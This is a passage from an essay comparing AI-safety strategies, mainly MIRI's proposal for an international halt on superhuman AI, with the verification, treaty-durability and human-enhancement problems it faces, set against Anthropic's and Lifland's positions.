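One of StanislavKrym's readers defended Amodei's refusal to stop alone. Suppose the chance of a good outcome is 80 per cent if Anthropic builds powerful AI quickly, and 60 per cent if another company does. If Anthropic stops, it leaves the job to a company less likely to do it well. This argument assumes that nobody else would stop too. If a joint halt had a 95 per cent chance of ending well, stopping first would be worthwhile as long as the others were more than 57 per cent likely to follow. Anthropic could avoid the risk that they wouldn't follow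 by promising to stop only if they do, but then each company would need a way to check whether the others had stopped.

### What an international halt would need

Critics of plans that depend on missing tools have to answer the same questions about their own proposals. MIRI concluded that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and in 2023 it began to prioritize policy and communication over research. It wants the major governments to agree to halt progress towards AI that is smarter than people. Yudkowsky and Soares argue for such a halt in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky had earlier written that a ban on large new training runs would have to be worldwide and indefinite, with no exceptions for governments or armies.

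MIRI's leading idea for what comes next is to use the time to make people more capable. Yudkowsky and Soares think humans shouldn't try to align superintelligence at their current level of ability and should leave the job to enhanced researchers. One possible way to enhance them is mind uploading, which means running a detailed copy of a person's brain on a computer.

This proposal needs several things that don't exist yet:

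- A treaty that the United States and China both accept, and that covers their armed forces.
- A reliable way for each side to check that the others have stopped. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that Anthropic considers this necessary for any pause. The letter quoted in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* asks governments to support an effort to develop the necessary technical and governance tools.
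- A way to keep the limits effective. As algorithms improve, people can build the same system with fewer chips, so governments would have to keep tightening the limits or restrict some research too.
- The enhancement itself. Nobody can scan a brain in anything like the detail that uploading would probably require, and improving people's intelligence by selecting embryos would take decades.

MIRI answers that a halt removes the deadline. If nobody is building dangerous AI, it doesn't matter much whether enhancement takes 30 years or 100. This is an advantage over the companies' plans, because enhancement is the least developed part of MIRI's proposal and also the part where a delay would do the least harm.

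Governments have to agree to the halt before anyone builds dangerous AI, and the agreement has to last. If it had a 3 per cent chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 40 per cent chance of surviving 30 years. With a 1 per cent chance each year, the figure would be 74 per cent. Anthropic has pointed to arms control for intermediate-range missiles as a loose model for a pause. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty on those missiles in 1987, and it ended in 2019.

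Some of these missing pieces still look easier to get than a goal-reader. Governments already know how to negotiate treaties, even if they don't currently want this one, and inspectors can count chips more easily than they can identify a model's goals. An incomplete agreement can also be useful. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, largely because they couldn't agree on how to verify a ban on underground tests.

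Enhancement would bring its own dangers. An uploaded person who thought thousands of times faster than everyone else could cause a disaster by accident, however kind they were. Supporters suggest enhancing many people slowly so that nobody gets too far ahead. Even then, the enhanced researchers might get only one chance to build a superintelligence safely. They could prepare much better than people can now, but they couldn't be sure a method would work the first time.

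Amodei objects to a pause partly because an authoritarian state might build powerful AI first. Yudkowsky and Soares think that with anything like current methods, a superintelligence would kill everyone no matter who built it, so winning the race would gain nothing. The disagreement therefore depends on how likely the leading company is to have working alignment tools when it needs them.

Lifland takes both dangers seriously. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than America's lead over China, so he wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international deal. If the talks fail and China seems determined to race, his fallback is for the United States to resume development as slowly as it can without losing, and to try to slow China down. American companies would then face a deadline again and need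 the missing alignment tools.
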